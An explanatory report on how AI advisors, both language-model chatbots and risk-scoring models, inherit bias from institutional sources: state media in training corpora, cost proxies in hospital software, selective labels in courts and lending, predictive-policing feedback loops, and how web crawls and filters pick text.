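# Bias that AI advisors inherit from institutional training data

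## What does it mean for an AI advisor to inherit an institution's bias?

An AI advisor is an AI system whose output people use to make decisions, such as a chatbot that answers a question about a rash or a program that flags hospital patients who may need extra care. AI advisors learn from material produced by institutions such as hospitals, police forces, welfare offices, courts, governments, newspapers and scientific journals, and they can pick up those institutions' habits and interests along with their information. For example, ChatGPT and Claude give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that the best explanation is that the models' training text included news scripted or selected by the Chinese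 state.

An institutional source is an organisation whose records or texts end up in training data. Inherited bias is a systematic skew in a model's output that comes from its training data rather than from a rule its developer chose. A skew is systematic when the errors tend in a particular direction, so a chatbot that gets dates wrong at random is unreliable but not biased in this sense.

### Scores and answers

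Some AI advisors learn from the records an institution makes in the course of its work, such as bills, arrest reports and benefit decisions. The developer uses thousands or millions of past cases to fit a model that predicts what happened afterwards from the facts known at the time. Given a new case, the model returns a number or a recommendation, such as a 70% chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, and a nurse or caseworker acts on it. The institution shapes almost everything such a model learns, because its staff decided whom to see, what to write down and what counted as an outcome.

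Chatbots, by contrast, are built on language models, which learn from a body of text called the corpus. They will answer almost any question, in sentences, from anyone. The corpus includes a ministry's press releases, but also forum posts, novels and recipes, so the ministry's influence on an answer depends on how much of the text about that subject it wrote or other people copied from it. The ministry may have almost no influence on answers about football but a great deal on answers about itself.

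(The line between the two isn't perfectly clean. A hospital can hand a language model a patient's notes and ask it for a risk estimate.)

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The software minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. If the corpus repeats a false sentence often enough, learning to predict it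 lowers the average just as well as learning to predict a true one.

In post-training, developers show the pretrained model examples of good replies, and people or other models rate its answers. This teaches it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. Much of a chatbot's tone and many of its refusals come from this stage.

Retrieval happens later still, while the chatbot is answering. The chatbot looks up documents, often on the web, and bases its answer on what it finds, without changing its weights.

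Bias can get in at any of these points, and a chatbot that retrieves a slanted page may well give a slanted answer. But if the chatbot links to the page, the user can see that a ministry published it and discount it accordingly, and the developer can immediately stop using it. Neither can do this with pretraining, which spreads the influence of millions of documents across the model's weights without labelling their sources. Brandon Stewart, a sociologist who worked on the China study, says in a summary from Princeton's school of public affairs, *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of specific training material afterwards without damaging the model. Outsiders can seldom check what material was used, because the companies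 behind the big commercial models don't disclose exactly what went into them.

That is why initial training is the main concern with chatbots. A model that learns from records usually has only one stage of training, so there is rarely any question about which stage caused the bias.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who write about bias in AI mean at least three things by the word, often without saying which. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on a political science site, the researchers behind the China study write of "political biases" and "demographic biases" within a single paragraph, and these are quite different faults. The meanings are:

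1. Departure from the facts. Medical journals publish trials in which a drug worked more readily than trials in which it failed. A chatbot that learned from the journals may therefore overstate how well the drug works, and overstate it to everybody alike.
2. Different treatment of groups. Suppose a hospital's model uses past cost as its measure of illness, and the hospital has spent less on poor patients than on equally ill rich ones. The model will rank the poor patients as less in need of care.
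3. A slant towards the institution's own view. Central banks write a good deal of what there is to read about interest rates. A chatbot that learned from them might treat stable prices as the obvious aim of policy and mention jobs as an afterthought, without making one false statement.

The hospital model has two of these faults, since its ranking also misstates how ill people are, but the faults can occur separately. For example, a chatbot could answer every question about the national budget with correct figures, but only those the finance ministry likes to quote, and give the same answers to rich and poor and in every language. It would be slanted even though it would pass both a fact-check and a test for discrimination.

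Each meaning also needs its own measure, and the one for slant is the least satisfactory. An auditor can check a factual claim if somebody has measured the thing in question. To check for unequal treatment, the auditor can compare groups, though people disagree about which differences are unfair. To measure slant, the auditor has to pick a neutral point, and there may not be one. The gap between the Chinese and English answers shows that the language of the question makes a difference, but not which answer is nearer the truth, because English text has institutions behind it as well. Waight and colleagues use English as their point of comparison on the grounds that it dominates training corpora and that models use it internally as a kind of pivot between languages. That seems a sensible way to measure a difference, but it doesn't make English neutral.

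### Inherited bias and deliberate bias

Most public argument about political bias in chatbots has concerned direct control by the companies that own them or by governments with power over those companies. Waight and colleagues give several examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose answers stayed close to the Chinese government's political preferences, and commentators pointed to China's regulatory power over the company. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, had steered it towards a particular political topic. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive results.

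An AI advisor can inherit an institution's bias even if the institution has no control over the advisor's developer. China's publicity officials don't run OpenAI or Anthropic, but they influence what newspapers in China print, and what those newspapers print ends up in the training corpus.

The definition depends on what the developer intended and leaves the institution's intentions open. An official who scripts a news story is trying to persuade people, but probably isn't trying to influence a language model. In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots in the past, though they expect governments to try in future if they haven't begun already. They compare the effect to data poisoning, in which someone plants text in training data to change how a model behaves, but this effect can happen without anyone planning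 it. Waight and colleagues extend the argument beyond states to companies, interest groups and religious denominations, although their six studies deal with governments.

In practice, inherited bias can be hard to separate from deliberate bias, because every developer chooses which text to include. If a developer selects clean, well-edited prose and ends up with a corpus that leans towards official publications, the skew is still inherited, because the developer did not intend it. An outsider who gets a flattering answer about the Chinese government from DeepSeek's model can't tell from that answer alone whether it came from the corpus, from post-training meant to satisfy a regulator, or from both.

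### Why developers want institutional sources anyway

For most purposes, it would be a mistake for developers to remove institutional text from training data, because institutional sources are often the most accurate ones available. Sometimes they are accurate almost by definition, because an election office publishes the polling hours and a court publishes its own filing deadlines. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that chatbots answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less full picture than state and local sources do. The problem in that case is, if anything, too little official information.

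Availability has the same effect. Waight and colleagues point out that traditional publishers of high-quality text are making it harder to access, while governments have long given theirs away.

Inherited bias is hard to correct because people bring very different questions to the same advisor. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, covers an October survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Of the people who used chatbots for election information, 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. In response to a separate question, 40% said they wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The state's own page is about the best source for finding a polling place, but a slant towards whoever runs the state would be a serious fault in advice on choosing a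 candidate. A developer who removed every official page to prevent that slant would make the answers about polling places worse.

### How many people ask

The use of chatbots for advice is best documented in health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the US health policy research group KFF, puts the share at 32% over the past year, so the figure looks fairly solid. Only 5% of the health users in the Pew survey called the information unhelpful, but this is weak evidence that it was right, since people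 can find a skewed answer as helpful as a sound one.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for financial advice depend on who is counted. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) describes a spring Gallup poll in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. The headline wrongly applies that figure to all Americans. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,000 adults, included people whether or not they had sought advice, and found that 25% had used AI in some way for their finances or investing. Much of that use was reading up on the subject. Nine per cent had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending because of what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

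JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a British survey that the law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help. These chatbot users were less likely than the others to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources. Using several sources somewhat reduces the worry about biased advice, but how much depends on what the other sources are, because a second opinion is a poor check if it comes from the same institution as the first.

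Estimates for politics vary the most. The October survey found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, which means that roughly 3% of all adults were asking for help choosing a candidate. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that about 56% of adults never use chatbots for information about politics, so as many as 44% may do so at least occasionally. The estimates probably differ because one question concerned a particular election and the other concerned politics in general. General look-ups are more common than either kind of advice about voting. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news.

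All of these surveys count people who chose to ask an AI for advice. They miss nearly everyone scored by a model trained on institutional records, because it is usually a hospital, welfare office, or similar institution that consults the model about them, and they may never find out.

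## How do an institution's records turn into biased recommendations?

Developers of models that score people want to predict things like how ill someone is or whether they will commit a crime. But an institution's records show only what it did or noticed, such as the treatment it billed for and the arrests its officers made. A model can predict those entries accurately and still give bad advice about the people.

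Institutional records commonly lead to biased recommendations in four ways. The model may predict the wrong quantity. The institution may have watched some people more closely than others. It may never have learned what happened to the people it turned away. And once staff act on the model's recommendations, those recommendations influence the next batch of records. Systems often have several of these faults at once.

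### Cost in place of illness

Developers call the quantity that a model learns to predict its label. If nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, they use a recorded one as a proxy label, such as arrests to stand in for crimes or spending to stand in for illness. A proxy causes trouble when it errs in a particular direction for particular people, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls label bias. Random errors do fairly little harm because they tend to cancel out over many cases.

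The best-documented example comes from US hospitals in the 2010s. Many ran care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals bought software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically became candidates for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider the programme.

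The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers could link the software's scores to later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function.

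Yet the software looked fair when the researchers checked it against cost. They counted a score *R* as unbiased for an outcome *Y* if E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White], meaning that Black and White patients with the same score later have the same average outcome. This roughly held when *Y* was cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. It didn't hold when *Y* was illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients, but they couldn't separate these reasons with their data.

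Suppose, as a simplified example, that each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending in group A but only $700 in group B, and that the hospital offers help to patients whose predicted spending reaches $10,000. A patient in group A qualifies with 10 units of illness, but a patient in group B needs 10,000 ÷ 700, or about 14.3 units, which is about 43% more. In general, if spending on group B is a fraction *r* of spending on equally ill people in group A, patients in group B must be 1/*r* times as ill to get the same help. A more accurate model wouldn't reduce this gap, because the model in this example already predicts cost perfectly.

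At the real hospital, too few Black patients were above the automatic threshold, given how sick they were. A headcount would not have revealed this and might have suggested that the software favoured them, since they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold. They were over-represented because they were sicker. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

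The often-quoted 46.5% figure probably overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no model can know in advance. A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate by comparing new models trained on the same patients and inputs but with different labels. Among the patients each model ranked highest, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the label differed, this is also good evidence that the label caused the bias.

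Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but chosen them at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The researchers' 2019 article described releasing an improved product as a goal for a future round of development, so the article is not evidence that hospitals received it.

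### Records of where the police looked

An offence gets into police records only if somebody reports it or an officer finds it, so the number recorded is the number of offences multiplied by the fraction the police learn of. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 drug offences each, and the police learn of 10% in one and 1% in the other. The records will contain 100 offences for the first and 10 for the second, and a model trained on them will rate the first neighbourhood as ten times as criminal.

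To measure this effect in practice, researchers need data on crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by applying rates from a 2011 national health survey, in which people report their own drug use, to a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely poor and non-white areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

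Lum and Isaac then ran the police's drug-crime records through an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest sellers of crime-prediction software, had published. The algorithm borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over past incidents at times *tᵢ*. Each incident raises the estimate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and nothing about anyone's race.

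For each day of 2011, the researchers recorded which parts of Oakland the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the survey found about the same level of drug use in every group. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

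This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, points out that it used no predictions PredPol had given to a police force. The company also objected that it didn't predict drug crime. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes its explanation that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company thereby concedes the main point about drug records, but its objection limits what the study shows about PredPol. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that the study used drug crime because surveys provide a comparison, and that reports from the public can be skewed too, because some communities report more crime than others.

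PredPol's founders answered with evidence from a real deployment. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol. The algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst drew it on the others. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day (*p* = 0.70). Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but there was also more crime there, and arrests per crime were no higher.

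The trial is good evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts it replaced. It can't show that either was fair, because both might have sent officers to the wrong places in the same way, and Brantingham and colleagues say they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They expect worse results from software that predicts arrests, or crimes that police have discretion over. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lum and Isaac used drug offences, which police mostly find by looking, while the trial used thefts, which victims mostly report. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

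Giving a model more information can worsen the bias caused by selective recording. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore give the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend.

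Zanger-Tishler and colleagues generalize this to models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Suppose that, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input goes up with the proxy and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving it out then improves predictions of the true outcome, but the developer will see accuracy fall because predictions of the proxy get worse.

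### People the institution turned away

A court finds out whether a defendant will come back for trial only if a judge releases them. A bank finds out whether someone will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a welfare office finds fraud only in the files it investigates. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from many fields, including child welfare assessment, hiring, medical testing and financial auditing.

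Let *X* be the information in a person's file, *Y* the outcome, and *D* = 1 mean that the institution released, lent to or investigated the person. The developer wants E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome for everyone with the same information on file, but the records give E[*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1], the average among those the institution chose. The two averages will usually differ if staff relied on information that helps predict the outcome but isn't in the file.

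Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Half have a relative in the courtroom who offers them a place to stay, but nobody writes this down. If released, 10% of these 50 would miss trial, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases only the 50 with relatives, so in the records, 10% of released defendants with this file miss trial. A model trained on these records will recommend releasing all 100 and predict that 10 will miss trial, when 25 would.

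Tests of the model have the same weakness if they use only cases with known outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misstated both accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure fairness only among accepted people, and considers using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. That is better than ignoring them, but the result then depends on the second model's accuracy, which can't be checked against actual repayment when no loan was made.

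It is tempting to assume that if officials discriminate against a group, a model that learns from their decisions will discriminate against it too. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that the model can instead end up favouring the group. Their main example is police searches. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who look the same on paper, and 14 people in each group are carrying something illegal. In each group, 20 people act nervously, and half of them are carrying. Of the 80 calm people, 5% are. Officers search only the nervous people in group A, but they are prejudiced against group B and search everyone in it. What a model learns then depends on its label:

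| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds something, using only people searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Whether officers search and find something, counting everyone else as innocent | 10% | 14% |

With the label in the top row, the model rates group B as much less suspicious, because prejudiced officers searched many innocent people from that group and the records include those searches. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Their formula for the predicted rate is μ + E[*U* | *U* ≥ *T*], where μ is the true rate among people with the same recorded details, *U* is how much an officer's unrecorded observations raise or lower the estimate for a particular person, and *T* is the level of *U* at which the officer decides to search. Prejudice against a group lowers *T* for that group, which lowers the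 average *U* among the people searched and therefore the predicted rate.

With either of the other labels, the model inherits the prejudice. Hiring software often learns to predict employers' past decisions, which is equivalent to predicting whom officers search. A welfare office that marked every uninvestigated claimant as honest would be using the label in the bottom row, and would rate the groups it investigated most as the most fraudulent. In the example, filling in the missing outcomes this way changes which group the model rates as more suspicious, though the developer may regard it as a minor step.

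A model that reverses the bias can still be unfair. In the example, its risk estimates are accurate for group B but far too high for group A. The proof also assumes that officers record the results of searches honestly. If they plant evidence on people in one group or overlook it in the other, the label is biased and the proof no longer applies.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in June 2025), a more recent study, measured the combined effect of biased inputs and missing outcomes in New York City's bail courts. It tested whether risk scores differ between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, but the city assigns bail judges more or less at random, and some release many more people than others. If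 one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge is quite that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient ones.

They found that a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For a linear model, this gap is

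Δ = Σ Γ*ₖ* β*ₖ*

where Γ*ₖ* is how much higher input *k* is for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave the same, and β*ₖ* is the weight the model puts on that input. To take invented figures, suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same, and a conviction adds 20 points to the score. That input alone then adds 2 points to the gap. Nearly all the standard inputs the researchers examined raised Black defendants' scores in this way.

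The researchers built this model from inputs that courts commonly use, so the 2.5 points do not describe any particular court's software. The figure may also be too low. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again, and if police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the measure of misconduct itself contains bias that the figure leaves out.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

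The records discussed so far are a fixed set of past cases. But if a police force sends patrols where a model recommends and then adds what they find to the training data, the model's recommendations affect the data it is later trained on. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn model, a standard device in probability theory, to work out the consequences.

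The urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability λ in either area, they add another ball of the same colour. Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of balls. The chance that the next new ball is red is

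λ*n*_A / (λ*n*_A + λ*n*_B) = *n*_A / (*n*_A + *n*_B)

The true crime rate cancels out, so new entries split between the areas, on average, exactly as the old ones did.

Suppose the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, even though crime is equally common in both. The next entry comes from A with probability 0.6. A's share becomes 61/101 if it does and 60/101 if it doesn't, so the expected share is (0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 0.6. The same holds at every later step, so the expected share is still 60% after ten years of patrols. If an officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the officer would find about as much crime in A as in B, and the force would learn that the crime rates are the same.

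In any one city, the share drifts before settling on a random value. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. If the counts start at 60 and 40, the value has about a 95% chance of falling between 50% and 69%. If they start at 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%, so a few chance discoveries early on can have a large and permanent effect. More data makes the estimate steadier but doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

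If crime rates differ at all, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of patrols, but it ends up with all of them. This can take a very long time. A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11, so if the areas start with equal counts, B's records have to grow about 31-billion-fold before B holds nine-tenths of the total. That is too slow to matter in practice, but the loop runs much faster if the software discards old data, as PredPol's did, because new entries then make up a larger share of the records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days, the model came to send every patrol to one of them, although estimated drug use there justified only 56.7%.

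Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports come in wherever officers are. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. This is another reason to expect less trouble from software that predicts burglary. But when the researchers simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. They also found that the loop disappears from the model if police discard some of their discoveries, discarding more in the places they patrol most.

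Lum and Isaac had already found feedback in their Oakland simulation. They assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes recorded in an area by 20%, added those crimes to the data and ran the algorithm again for the next day. Over the year, it predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the areas it had already chosen. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but gives little evidence of how much more they actually find.

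Lending can also create a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a lender that retrains its model only on the people it accepted. In one of its mathematical examples, the model accepts only one type of applicant, and the lender sees only good outcomes. Retraining on those outcomes makes the rule more extreme, until it reaches the limit the developer has set. The lender has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected, so retraining can't correct the model's mistakes about them.

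### Models pretrained on patients' records

Most of the models above predict one outcome from a fairly short list of facts. Some newer medical models learn from whole patient records, much as a language model learns from text. They treat a patient's visits, diagnoses and prescriptions as a sequence, and many learn to predict the next entry. A hospital can then adapt one model to many tasks, such as predicting which patients will return within 30 days.

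Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, compared six pretrained models with conventional ones on 14 tasks, using the records of about 5.3 million patients at a large New York medical centre. They divided patients into thirds by how often they used medical care. No model worked equally well for all three groups, but the conventional models had the largest gaps, as they did when the researchers compared patients by race and sex. In a fairness ranking of eight approaches, where lower is better, the best conventional models averaged 7.1 and the pretrained ones between 3.5 and 4.7.

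This is encouraging, but the tests measure only how well a model predicts other entries in the record. If someone with diabetes never sees a doctor, the record contains no diagnosis. A model that predicts no diagnosis is then scored as correct, just as the care-management software was for predicting cost. The medical centre had also not recorded race for 61.7% of patients, which made it harder to check for racial bias.

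Pang and colleagues also tested a model trained on records from another institution, Stanford. It did worse than a model of the same design trained in New York, partly because the two institutions used different codes and the Stanford model didn't recognise some of the entries. Training on national records would probably help with differences between hospitals, but it would do much less for people who seldom see a doctor, since their records would be just as thin.

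### Telling real differences from recorded ones

Some recorded differences between groups are real. Older people have more heart attacks than younger people, and some streets have more burglaries than others. A model that ignored such differences would give worse advice, sometimes harming the people it was meant to protect. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they had an accurate forecast of crime and didn't act on it for fear of bias.

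A real difference between groups can still be the wrong basis for a decision. Care for Black patients at the hospital cost less than care for equally ill White patients, and the software predicted this correctly. The mistake was to treat lower cost as a sign of better health.

The most direct way to find out whether a recorded difference reflects the world is to compare it with a measure that the institution's decisions didn't produce. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study of Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police arrested Black people for it at a higher rate than white people. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people were speeding in different neighbourhoods. Speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for speeding, so at least part of the difference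 in tickets came from enforcement. If the difference had disappeared, that would have been good evidence that the tickets reflected how people drove.

In medicine, blood tests and blood pressure readings can serve the same purpose, though only for patients whose doctors measured them. Where officials decide whom to accept or release, researchers can look for something close to random assignment, as with the New York judges. An institution could also accept a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. A bank would lose some money by doing this, and a court would have to release some people it thinks are dangerous, so random acceptance is much easier to propose for loans than for bail.

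Each of these measures has faults. People may hide drug use from a survey, and the Oakland estimates placed drug users where they lived, which may not be where they used drugs. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors, often in homes, and that people have much more reason to hide it from the police than from a health survey. That seems right, and a gap of about 200 to 1 would still be large even if the survey were quite inaccurate, though a gap of 10% or 20% would be much harder to interpret.

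For most crimes, nobody has an independent measure of what a particular person has done. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had records of who the police arrested again, but they had to simulate who committed further offences. They repeated the analysis under different assumptions about how closely neighbourhood is related to offending, and whether a model should use neighbourhood depended on the assumption.

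## Which institutions' texts get into a language model, and why those?

Language models get most of their training text from the web. Whether a ministry's report or a local newspaper's story reaches a training corpus depends on who links to it, its format, who owns the copyright and how it scores on automatic filters. Hardly anyone checks whether it is true. Since the big chatbot companies disclose so little about their training data, the best evidence comes from open corpora, whose builders publish their methods.

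### Getting crawled

Most open corpora start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them, collects two to three billion pages roughly every month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

The crawler can't fetch everything, so it gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone following links would reach a site. The centrality of site *x* is

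H(*x*) = Σ 1/d(*y*, *x*)

where the sum runs over all other sites *y*, and d(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A thousand sites that link directly to a ministry add 1,000 to its score, while a thousand sites two links away add 500. This should help national governments and well-known universities, and work against new or obscure organisations.

But Common Crawl doesn't necessarily archive every page of a prominent site. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found almost no relationship across 5.7 million sites between how fully Common Crawl had covered a site and how many of its pages passed a quality filter (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, estimates that one crawl in early 2024 missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. National and regional news publishers and scholarly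 repositories accounted for a disproportionate share of the missed pages. The estimate assumes that the skipped pages were as good as the fetched ones.

Smaller organisations may be missing altogether. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, randomly sampled 10,000 registered Slovak domains. Of these, 7,787 answered a request, but only 2,254 appeared in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls.

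File format also affects which texts get in. Institutions often publish their most substantial documents as PDFs, which corpus builders ignored for years because text is hard to extract from them. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus built from PDFs alone by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Until April 2025, Common Crawl cut off files larger than one megabyte. In one 2023 crawl, this truncated 25.6% of PDFs but only about 2% of ordinary web pages. Hugging Face downloaded the truncated files again where it could, but many of the older links were dead, so it was more likely to recover full documents from institutions that had kept their old addresses working.

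The finished corpus has more than 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Many of its biggest English sources are file-hosting services, but government sites, state legislatures and scientific publishers also rank high. In other languages the leading sources include the European Union's law portal, Spain's official gazette and several Japanese ministries.

### Language detection and duplicates

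Developers next run a program that guesses each document's language, and discard those in languages they don't want. Hugging Face's detector worked poorly on tables and on pages full of symbols, so the company temporarily removed tables before running it. Other cleaning rules also handle tables badly. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German corpus whose builders deleted lines that were mostly numbers or capital letters. This removes a lot of junk, but it can also delete data published by a statistics office, which puts much of its information in tables.

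Removing copies usually has a larger effect. These are the English documents left after each step in Hugging Face's pipeline:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Language detection | 582.7 million |
| Removal of exact copies | 363.7 million |
| Removal of spam | 313.4 million |
| Removal of near-copies | 206.9 million |
| Selection of the most "educational" documents, for a separate corpus | 23.0 million |

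To find near-copies, the software estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of short phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases across the two. If each has 1,000 phrases and they share 900, the similarity is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. A news agency story that fifty papers reprint word for word may therefore count once, while a government message that fifty papers put in their own words can count fifty times. The method also misses documents written to a template if enough details change. Hugging Face was surprised to find that one of its larger sources was a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

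The advantage of a long-lived page depends on how widely the developer searches for duplicates. For FineWeb, an earlier corpus of web pages, Hugging Face removed duplicates only within each crawl. An official page that stayed online for years could therefore enter the corpus once for every crawl that fetched it, while a news story that disappeared after a month would enter at most once.

### How a quality filter works

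A quality filter scores the remaining documents and keeps those that resemble text somebody has judged good. Usually, the developer collects some reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and a random sample of web pages. A small model, called a classifier, learns to tell the two groups apart by their words and phrases. The developer then runs the classifier on every page and keeps, say, the top-scoring 10%.

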